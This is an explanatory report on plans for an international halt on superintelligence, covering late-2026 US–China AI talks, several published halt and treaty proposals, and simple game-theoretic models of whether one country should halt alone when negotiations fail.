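# What happens to plans for an international halt on superintelligence if the negotiations stall

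## Phased halt plans and the points at which they can stall

A halt on superintelligence is a proposed ban on the training and research that would lead to AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Existing AI systems would stay in use. Campaign groups and research institutes have published several phased plans for a halt, in which countries first restrict AI development on their own territory, then negotiate a treaty, then keep it in force until it is safe to resume development. As of early December 2026, no halt treaty is under negotiation, so any account of what happens when negotiations fail has to rely on plans and drafts.

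### What a halt would forbid, and the dispute over it

Superintelligence does not exist yet, so a ban has to cover the work that leads up to it. The usual proposal is to limit the size of training runs, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total used to train a model is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. Under such a halt, a company could keep selling a model it trained last year but could not train a much larger successor. Research that gets more ability out of the same amount of computing is harder to police, and a ban that did not cover it would weaken over time.

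In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which defines superintelligence by ability. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders pushes plan to ward off AI ‘catastrophe for humanity’*, a system counts as superintelligent if it exceeds the human brain in most functions or could threaten humanity. "Most functions" is a lower threshold than "all cognitive tasks". Wherever the threshold is set, regulators would have to decide when improvement across many abilities has gone too far.

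Advocates of a halt mainly fear that developers will build something they cannot control or take back. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California at Berkeley, argues that the companies themselves admit there is a good chance that human life ends if they succeed. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he compared the enterprise to Russian roulette. Some also argue that milder rules would not be enough. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argue that regulators cannot approve models one at a time because nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. They think government approval would make things worse because companies would continue dangerous work with official backing.

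On 30 November, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued against a halt, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams quotes his three reasons, which are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Instead of a halt, he wants independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor.

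If testers could tell a safe model from a dangerous one, Amodei's rules would provide much of the safety of a halt with fewer sacrifices, so the choice between them depends largely on whether Westover and Sheffield are right about testing. The separate worry about authoritarian states would be much weaker if those states stopped too, which phased plans are meant to bring about.

### Why national restrictions come before the treaty

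The reasons for starting with national measures, which restrict AI development within one country, are mostly practical. A legislature can bind the companies on its soil without other countries' agreement, whereas a treaty needs the consent of every state it binds, and developers keep training models during the negotiations. Domestic rules also create things a treaty will need later, such as a regulator who knows where the large data centres are, records of chips and training runs, and penalties that have survived a court case. A government that asks its rival to stop while its own companies race ahead will also have trouble sounding serious.

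The objection is that a country that halts before the treaty is agreed gives up its best bargaining chip, its own restraint, before it gets anything in return. Until then it maintains a lone halt, which is a halt by one country, or a few, while capable rivals continue. Meanwhile, those rivals reduce its lead, which is the gap, in months of progress, between the most advanced developer and the next.

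The burden of halting first depends on which country does it. A country with no leading AI developers would give up little, but its halt would also stop little development. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reported President Trump's view in November that the United States leads in AI, China is second and no other country is close. If that is right, an American halt would stop the world's most advanced developers, and the most important treaty would be one with China.

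### Four places where the sequence can break

A careful plan would include a fallback provision, a written rule for what happens if governments fail to agree on the treaty, agree on only part of it, or later see it collapse. The plan might need this rule at four points.

In the simplest failure, one country has passed its national measure, but talks never open because no capable rival will negotiate a treaty. That country must then decide whether to keep the measure, though its law may partly settle this in advance. A sunset clause ends the measure on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, and a reciprocity condition ties the country's restraint to what others do. A relaxation condition sets a test that must be met before the limits loosen. If only a treaty can meet that test, the country's halt could continue indefinitely without one.

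Talks may also stall, meaning that they are open or promised but produce no binding limits. A stall is harder to recognise than a refusal because another round is always scheduled and there is no clear day on which to declare failure. A rival that is still training models has a reason to keep the meetings going. The country that halted first then has to choose between holding out for the full treaty and accepting a smaller deal that the other side will sign, such as a duty to report accidents. A smaller deal might build the trust needed for a larger one, but it might equally let both governments claim success and stop negotiating.

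A phased plan can also stall after governments sign a partial deal. The treaty might bind a group of allies but leave out a state with the chips and engineers to continue, or it might cap the largest training runs but governments never adopt the promised rules on research. Work then moves to wherever the limits do not apply. Members have to decide whether to press the holdouts with chip export controls and sanctions, and how far beyond that they are willing to go.

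The last point at which a plan can fail is after the treaty enters into force, when a party it cannot do without withdraws. Arms control treaties often contain a supreme-interests clause, which lets a state leave if extraordinary events threaten its highest interests. They also often set a notice period between announcing withdrawal and being free of the treaty. The remaining parties must then decide whether to leave as well. Their decision depends largely on breakout time, which is how long the departing state would need to build a forbidden system once it stops complying. If breakout time is shorter than the notice period, a warning may come too late to be useful. Some arrangements respond to a departure with a snapback, the automatic return of a suspended measure when a stated condition fails. For instance, parties that had lifted chip controls on one another could agree that the controls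 return at once if any party leaves.

A country could face several of these situations in turn, for example if it accepted a partial deal after negotiations stalled and another signatory then withdrew.

### US–China talks on AI in late 2026

The United States and China hold talks on AI, but the name of the talks makes them sound closer to a halt on superintelligence than they are. The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI of every kind, so the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" is a forum on AI in general.

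China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade and economic consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the talks. Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended the next day, and both governments then published almost the same commitments: a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The American text refers to SI and promises the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese text refers to AI and promises it "in" November. Neither passage limits what anyone may build. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super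 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Soon after the agreement, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. A halt treaty would need some international means of inspection and enforcement, so Kratsios's position rules out such a treaty for as long as it holds. China's response was warmer. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the dialogue an "important pathway" and wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). China was seeking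 a say in the rules but did not offer to slow development.

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. The reported remarks describe exchanges of information and methods and include no commitment to slow development. The incident channel was still not working in mid-November. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cites Reuters sources who said communication had relied largely on direct contact between senior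 officials.

The rivalry continued in the same weeks. The United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains and promised to work together against theft and smuggling of the technology. A Chinese spokeswoman objected to closed, exclusive groupings. The United States also tightened its export curbs on chips just before Trump flew to Shenzhen, where he met Xi on 19 November alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Both sides called the talks constructive, and the Chinese readout included a pledge to cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

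At the summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA. That same week, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. The second remark is compatible with some kind of safety agreement, but probably not with a halt, which would cost the leading companies much of their valuations.

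The most specific result of the Shenzhen talks is an agreement on military AI that appears in no written statement released afterward. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same article cites a narrower precedent from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands.

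Even at face value, the Shenzhen understanding restricts one use of AI and does not limit development. Bessent made the same distinction, saying that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that in the race "we must stay ahead".

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave 27 November as the date of the next US-China dialogue on AI. Accounts of what that round produced are hard to find. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi are due to meet within days, for the fourth time this year. It also reports that in November the two militaries were still finalising a memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing had made public after the September visit, and that disagreements among American officials had slowed progress. A halt treaty would ask far more of both sides than accident prevention, an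 old subject on which both gain from agreement.

### Calls for a pause in Congress

The United States does not have the first phase of a phased plan in place. Federal rules for the leading companies are mostly voluntary, including an accord on safety audits that six chief executives signed with Trump in September. Pressure for stronger rules has grown since the November elections, which gave Democrats control of Congress from January. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence, and wrote that this could not wait until 2027. A group called Irreplaceable has started a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. In a September poll by AP and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

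That figure is weaker evidence of public support for a halt than it may seem, since people who find the pace too fast may be content with slower development. The leading proposals in Congress, according to AP, are also milder than a ban: federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and, from some lawmakers, a "kill switch" for AI systems. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees bipartisan interest in several areas but expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. A ban would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

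Sanders intends to bring his bill back in January. Companies that violated it could be broken up, and their executives could face decades in prison. According to Common Dreams, the pause on advanced AI would last until federal regulations are in place, a condition American regulators could meet whether or not China had stopped.

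## What the published plans say about failed talks

Of the four main published plans for stopping superintelligence, only ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* puts national restrictions before the treaty. The other three delay binding limits until governments, above all those of the United States and China, agree on them. If talks failed, a country following ControlAI's plan could be halting alone, while under the other plans no country would have stopped. How well each plan would handle failed talks depends on what triggers its restrictions, what must happen before they take effect, what it says about a treaty that is never agreed, and who decides.

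### When the restrictions begin

*A Narrow Path*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a three-phase response to the risk of human extinction from AI. In Phase 0, Safety, countries immediately pass laws and create institutions that prevent the development of AI beyond human control. In Phase 1, Stability, they set up international institutions so that rivalry between states, or a rogue project, does not undo the national measures. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists learn to measure intelligence and to engineer AI that is safe by design. ControlAI expects Phase 0, if governments carry it out correctly, to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years.

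Any country can start Phase 0 of ControlAI's plan immediately, without waiting for others. But the 20-year figure is plausible only if every country capable of building superintelligence adopts the measures at roughly the same time, because "anyone" includes companies in places that have passed no such laws. A country acting alone would gain much less time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. ControlAI wants a coordinated response rather than one that a single power imposes.

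Scher and his co-authors belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that favours a halt. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit that some existing models exceed. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and a ban on some kinds of research would stop developers from getting around the cap with better algorithms. Because no government is ready to sign this, an appendix describes six stages by which the United States and China might work up to it.

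In stage one, the two heads of state issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips. In stage two, the two countries open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems every year, and warn each other before very large training runs. They negotiate limits only in stage three, while testing ways to verify them, and the limits take effect in stage four. Stage five is the long period in which researchers work on making superintelligence safe, and stage six is its eventual development.

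The paper also lists steps that governments could take today, including regular information sharing between AI companies and officials, a federal team to assess models, and plans for responding to incidents. None of the domestic measures on the list would cap a training run, so the United States could complete all of them and still have no halt. Under this scheme, US–China relations in late 2026 are somewhere in the first two stages. The two countries have agreed on an incident channel but have published no commitment to give advance notice of training runs.

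*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It sets the same limits on training but makes the treaty the first step. In a footnote, the authors advise against smaller steps that would let AI development continue while preserving the option of stopping it later. They think the situation is already out of hand and doubt that it will become much clearer before it is too late. Once the treaty is in force, each member has 120 days to find its large clusters of AI chips and move them into facilities open to international monitoring.

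The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario that follows Plan A, a course of events the group recommends but does not predict. Plan A is less than a halt. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, the United States and China set up a joint system that tracks almost all AI chips, then let AI improve under a shared ceiling that rises at the same rate in both countries. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI comparable to the most brilliant humans and use it to work on safety. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim is to spread the development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

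In the scenario, alarming developments in the late 2020s persuade the American government to act. Its analysts warn that slowing down alone would give China a dangerous advantage, so the president proposes the joint system without first restricting American companies, and China accepts. A separate, incremental list of near-term policies accompanies the scenario. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a mostly critical review, praises one of them, narrowing the gap between the models that AI companies use internally and those they release.

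### If the treaty does not come

ControlAI's outline of the phases has no fallback provision, no deadline for Phase 1, and no test for deciding that Phase 1 has failed. A government that had passed Phase 0 laws and could not find treaty partners would have to decide for itself whether to keep those laws. It might see the 20-year figure as a reason to be patient, but that figure makes sense only if the other capable countries have stopped too.

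MIRI's six-stage plan includes no steps to take if talks fail. The appendix that lays out the stages contains no deadlines, no test for moving from one stage to the next and no instructions for a stage that stalls. It presents the stages as "one possible pathway" and a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, although the paper elsewhere proposes a staged approach. The closest the plan comes to a contingency is a line in stage five about adapting the agreement to a changing geopolitical environment, but by then the agreement is already in force.

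The effects of a stall can still be inferred. If the talks stopped in stage three, the two countries would have their secure channels, annual disclosures and warnings of large training runs, and both would still be training models. Failure would therefore harm each of them less than it would harm a country that had followed ControlAI's sequence and stopped first, but the measures left in place would do little to prevent superintelligence.

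A stall also makes the agreement less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP when talks begin would take about 3.7 × 10^22 after three years. In a little over four years it would take less than 10^22, the level below which developers would not have to report a training run. The trend might not hold, and progress can come in jumps. By the same estimates, the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

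The draft allows negotiators to lower the thresholds to compensate, but each reduction would subject smaller groups of chips to inspection. Even a lower cap on training would not be enough if a company had already trained a system that could do much of the work of AI research before the agreement was signed. Scher and colleagues write that governments would then have to control the running of existing models as well, which would require more invasive measures. Their draft might therefore be sufficient when talks start but out of date by the time both sides are ready to sign it.

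Both treaty drafts also leave room for a partial deal, with the expectation that different treaties would cover different parts of the text, as happened with nuclear weapons. Governments agreed on the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1956, the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, and the START arms reduction treaty was signed in 1991 after nine years of intermittent negotiation. Neither introduction explains which part should come first or whether governments should accept one part without the others. MIRI's case for restricting research suggests, however, that a cap on training without a research ban would gain time but eventually fail.

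Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an agreement already in force could fail because of countries outside it or secret state projects inside it. They write that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence against the risk of "nullifying the agreement" and building it themselves. The draft agreement has articles on withdrawal and on last-resort military action against violators, but the paper's discussion of this dilemma offers no rule for resolving it. Two governments with the same intelligence about a suspected project could therefore reach opposite decisions.

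The AI Futures Project has gone further in writing down alternatives. Besides Plan A, it has sketched Plans B, C and D, which cover less cooperative worlds, and Plan S, a complete shutdown of AI development. Plan B, for example, involves pressure on countries that stay outside a deal. The sketches are short, and one of the authors, replying to readers of the group's announcement, said that they contain less detail than the main scenario and that Plan S ends ambiguously. The sketches don't include a procedure for moving from one plan to another when talks fail.

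Plan S is closest to what this report calls a halt, but the group prefers Plan A, and *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* gives two reasons. First, a permanent pause would almost certainly fall apart within years or decades, after which the race would resume, perhaps in worse conditions. Second, the longer the pause lasted, the more likely a secret project would be to succeed. In Plan A, the two countries therefore use the time the deal gives them to solve the safety problem before the deal breaks. The author who replied to readers still called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

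This is a fair objection to any plan that relies on a treaty of unlimited length. It is weaker against a halt that ends when a safety test is met, unless the test takes longer to pass than the treaty lasts. MIRI would lift restrictions only after meeting conditions such as a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), which it thinks could take decades. The two groups disagree more about how dangerous it would be to build human-level AI in the meantime and rely on it for help than about whether treaties collapse.

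### Who decides in a deadlock

Under MIRI's draft, an Executive Council runs the agreement by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China. If they disagreed, the existing limits would stay in place, since neither country could loosen or tighten them alone. The head of the coalition's technical body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. If someone discovered a far more efficient way to train AI, and the two countries disagreed about how to respond, the old threshold would return within a month.

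The treaty draft on the book's website gives power to a larger council of 15 members, made up of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten members elected by a conference of all the parties. If the council cannot reach consensus on a change within 24 hours, a majority decides, so neither the United States nor China could block a new limit on its own. That reduces the risk of deadlock but probably also makes both countries less willing to sign. MIRI defends its smaller council by arguing that it reflects where power over AI lies.

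The drafts also differ on what happens when officials fail to act. In MIRI's version, training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so either government could hold up all of them. In the book's version, a run may go ahead if the international agency has not responded within 30 days, but the agency can extend that period as often as it likes.

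All of these rules apply to a treaty that already exists. Neither ControlAI's outline nor MIRI's six stages makes anyone responsible for declaring that the talks have failed, so each government would decide for itself, presumably under pressure from domestic companies that wanted to resume development.

Plan A leaves such disputes to political leaders. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after release. Chinese regulators think the method is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts the same one. The review *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is only an informed use of force. Each government could destroy much of the other's computing capacity but would lose its own in doing so, and the two would have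 no agreed procedure for settling disputes first. Both would want to know the procedure before accepting the arrangement.

One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include, and that letting nations "muddle through" with full transparency about research would still be better than the present situation. That comparison is reasonable, but it does not address the reviewer's point that the missing procedure could keep the two governments from signing at all. If the reviewer is right, leaving the hard question until after the deal makes the talks more likely to fail.

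### Where a failed halt might lead

MIRI's governance team had earlier described four ways governments might respond to advanced AI, which together give a rough picture of what could follow a failed halt. In the team's preferred scenario, countries first build an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI internationally, and later use it for a coordinated Halt. In the US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and to gain control over AI development worldwide. A Light-Touch world looks much like the present one, with few restrictions. Under Threat of Sabotage, countries use sabotage and deterrence to slow one another down.

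How the talks fail affects which scenario is likely to follow. A stall could easily lead to the Light-Touch world, because governments could carry on as before without announcing a change of policy. An outright refusal by China would help American officials who argue that the only safe course is to win, which is the reasoning behind a national project. Sabotage becomes more tempting after a treaty collapses amid accusations of cheating, particularly if inspections have shown each side where the other keeps its chips.

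Preparing for a treaty could help an Off Switch or one of its rivals. MIRI's list of immediate steps includes finding out where the world's AI chips are and placing AI strategy under an organisation led by the White House. A government would need both whether it intended to halt or to race, and it could also use a map of foreign data centres to choose targets. This is not a strong reason to avoid the preparations, since governments have their own reasons to make them, but advocates of a halt cannot count on the preparations being used for one.

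A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that the scenario had overlooked a government takeover of the AI companies. If American leaders came to believe that superintelligence was near and dangerous, the commenter said, they would be unlikely to leave it to private companies, and they already had legal tools such as the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry. Although this is only a reader's comment, the difficulty it raises is real, because the alarm that is supposed to bring a president to the negotiating table could also lead him to take over the companies and continue their work.

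### Whether rivals would accept the bargain

Dave Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that Plan A concentrates on whether a deal could be verified and neglects whether both sides could want the same deal. China might accept Plan A because it would gain access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, but those are the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. A deal that preserved a clear American lead would look to Beijing like containment, and inspections cannot resolve that disagreement over terms.

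He also doubts that leaders will agree once they understand the danger. Chinese officials might understand it and still prefer a weaker AI industry under their own control to a stronger one open to foreign inspectors. An American president could not impose the deal at home alone, because private companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money, courts hear property claims and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. Much of the verification technology does not exist yet.

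Much of this criticism also applies to MIRI's draft. MIRI accepts that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI, and expects political will to appear when leaders understand the risk of extinction. The early stages avoid some of the criticism because they require little, but the argument over who gives up what would return in stage three, when the two governments would have to negotiate limits.

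Plan A argues that China has reason to agree to a halt because a country losing a race should welcome an enforced tie. This argument depends on the size of the American lead. The critical review puts that lead at about eight months and doubts that China would expect to lose. In reply, a co-author of Plan A conceded that the case for Chinese agreement would be much weaker if China caught up or did not think a gap of a few months mattered, but added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. A stall could therefore improve the prospects for a treaty if it lasted long enough for China to take the lead.

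ControlAI's sequence gives rivals a weaker incentive to join. If one country has already halted, a rival can get much of the safety benefit while continuing its own work. The rival would join if it feared its own AI as much as its competitor's, or if members offered it something that outsiders could not get. MIRI suggests offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with sanctions where those are not enough. Such benefits would have to be worth more to the rival than the chance to take the lead.

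Friedman would start smaller, with narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that either side can reverse, outside help with disputes, and domestic laws that survive a change of government. This resembles the early stages of MIRI's plan, but Friedman pays more attention to what happens when a stage goes wrong. But if superintelligence is only a few years away, as the AI Futures Project believes it could be, a slow series of modest agreements might not lead to a halt in time.

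Friedman reports that Plan A's individual authors give it a 3 to 15% chance of happening, and that their analysis puts the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. If the first range refers to governments striking the deal, the chance that they strike it and it is still in good order ten years later is only about 2 to 8%. These are judgements about an unprecedented treaty and could be far off, but they make Plans B, C, D and S seem more important than their short sketches suggest.

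The table sets out how the four plans deal with the same questions.

| Plan | What starts the restrictions | What they wait for | If the treaty does not come | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, *A Narrow Path* | A government's decision to act now | Nothing; international institutions follow in Phase 1 | No rule in the outline of the phases | Each government at home; the outline names no one to declare Phase 1 a failure |
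| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | A US–China agreement, reached in stage three and in force in stage four | Confidence-building, disclosure and tests of verification | No branch for a failed stage; the authors accept that an agreement in force might fail | The United States and China by consensus, once the agreement is in force |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | The treaty's entry into force | Agreement among governments | The authors advise against smaller first steps and refer governments that want them to separate MIRI work | A council of 15, mostly by majority |
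| AI Futures Project, Plan A | A US–China deal after a series of alarming AI developments | China's agreement | Short sketches of Plans B, C, D and S, with no procedure for switching between them | National leaders, case by case |

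## Whether a national halt makes sense when others do not follow

When talks on a treaty fail, a country that has halted can stay halted or go back to building superintelligence. The choice depends mainly on how dangerous superintelligence would be and how likely a rival is to build it anyway. Economists, philosophers and forum writers have formally modeled both questions. Some conclude that a country should stop even if its rival does not, and others that stopping alone is justified only if catastrophe is certain. They disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about the rival.

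### The choice as a small model

The following model is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are assumptions, not estimates. It scores each outcome from one country's point of view. Catastrophe is worth 0, building superintelligence first and safely is worth 1, nobody building it is worth S, and a rival building it safely is worth R. Building superintelligence ends in catastrophe with probability p, whoever builds it, and a rival builds it during the halt with probability q.

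Suppose for now that a country that races is sure to win. It then gets 1 unless catastrophe follows, so racing is worth 1 − p. If it halts alone, nobody builds with probability 1 − q, which is worth S. With probability q a rival builds, and the country gets R if the rival's system turns out safe. Halting alone is therefore worth

(1 − q)S + q(1 − p)R

and it beats racing when this sum is larger than 1 − p. Moving the terms that contain 1 − p to one side gives (1 − q)S > (1 − p)(1 − qR), which means that halting is better when

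p > 1 − (1 − q)S / (1 − qR).

A country with S = 0.8 and R = 0.3 would like to win but would much rather see no superintelligence than a rival's. If the rival is very likely to build it (q = 0.9), halting alone makes sense for this country only when the chance of catastrophe is above about 0.89. The threshold falls to about 0.53 at q = 0.5 and about 0.26 at q = 0.1.

A fallback provision is therefore worth having to the extent that it lowers q, the chance that the rival builds. If a government puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.6 and its rival is 90% likely to build, racing is worth 0.40 and halting about 0.19, so the government should race even though it expects catastrophe. If pressure, smaller agreements or both bring q down to 0.5, halting is worth 0.46 and becomes the better choice. A provision that only prolongs the country's own halt does not lower q.

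The value of S matters almost as much. Even if the rival is certain to stop, halting is the better choice only when p is above 1 − S, or 0.2 with these numbers. Scher and colleagues call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, which in this model implies an S above 0.9. Someone who expects superintelligence to end disease and poverty might set S at 0.4, which would raise the threshold at q = 0.1 from 0.26 to 0.63. Two people who agree about the danger and the rival can therefore still disagree about the halt if they value a world without superintelligence differently.

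### Loosening the assumptions

If a country that races has only an even chance of building superintelligence first, racing is worth (1 − p)(1 + R)/2, or 0.65(1 − p), and the thresholds fall.

| Chance that a rival builds during the halt (q) | Threshold if racing always wins | Threshold if racing wins half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | None: halting is better at any risk |

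The right-hand column probably makes a halt look better than it is. A rival strong enough to win half the time is also strong enough to build superintelligence during a halt, so a country in an even race will rarely face a q of 0.1 unless something other than weakness holds the rival back. A clear leader's rivals need longer to build it, but the leader gives up the most by stopping.

Haste can also raise p. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of this effect, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI is safe with a probability equal to its safety level. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 in a disaster and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is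 the enmity between teams. R in the illustration above equals 1 − e, so an R of 0.3 corresponds to an enmity of 0.7.

A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but it also accepts more risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these two effects balance at a safety level of μ/(en), where n is the number of teams. If that figure exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams run a 50% chance of disaster and five teams run an 80% chance. If the two teams were half as hostile, they would take no risk.

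In this model, a lone halt helps by removing competitors. If one of the five teams drops out, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 75%, but if three drop out, it falls to 50%. A country that hosts most of the leading companies would therefore do more good by stopping than one that hosts a single contender. In the illustration, haste can make halting the better choice. If a builder runs a 30% risk when unhurried and a 50% risk when racing, then at q = 0.5 halting is worth 0.505 and racing 0.50. Without the effect of haste, racing would be worth 0.70.

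Armstrong and colleagues also found that when two equally hostile teams learn each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. That result is troubling for treaties that depend on inspection. But teams in this model choose their safety level once and cannot react to one another afterwards, and transparency looks better in later models that let them react.

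Builders also differ in caution. A government may think its own companies would run a 20% risk and a rival's a 60% risk. At q = 0.5 it would value racing at 0.80 and halting at 0.46, so it would race. If the rival were as careful as its own companies, halting would still be worth only 0.52. The rival's recklessness therefore has little effect on the decision, because the country gains little even if the rival succeeds. The decision depends mostly on the government's belief that its own companies are careful, and rival governments can easily believe the same of their own companies at the same time.

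The number of possible builders matters more. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. If each of three rivals had an independent 30% chance of building during the halt, the chance that at least one would build would be about 66%. A government that judged each rival unlikely to build could still badly underestimate the chance that at least one would.

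### Whether a halt persuades or emboldens rivals

So far q has been fixed, but a rival may respond to the halt itself. It may take the halt as a sign that the danger is real, or as a chance to get ahead. Economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have worked out conditions for each response in two papers about competing firms, and they suggest that the results may also apply to the United States and China.

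*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed, slower pace. Once the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. Of the kinds of pattern the paper compares, only racing is stable when that risk is low, both racing and pacing are stable when it is moderate, and only pacing is stable when it is high.

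Pacing together can be better for both firms even at risks that sound modest. If profits would grow by 10% a year with both firms racing, and by 5% with both keeping to the speed of safety research, then under the model's formula pacing is better for both once the risk of disaster in a race passes about 5% a year. When both firms pace, the leader also halts alone for a limited time. It goes some distance past the threshold, and its lead then gives it room to pause until either safety research or its rival catches up. Pausing benefits the leader because the rival has its own reasons to avoid disaster.

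*Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, models stopping as permanent. When the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each sees immediately what the other does, both stop by a definite point, because the first to stop knows that its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too. If the news travels slowly, the rival's response comes too late, and both may keep racing until disaster is certain. The same can happen if each firm thinks the other is probably the type that never stops. However, quick detection also means that a firm loses little by waiting, and each would prefer to stop second.

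If a government halts alone, these results make it important that a rival can see the halt and believe it. A halt that foreign inspectors can check is more likely to lower q than one the government merely announces. The halt can also persuade a rival only if the rival already thinks the danger is serious. Otherwise, the rival will see it as a chance to take the lead.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

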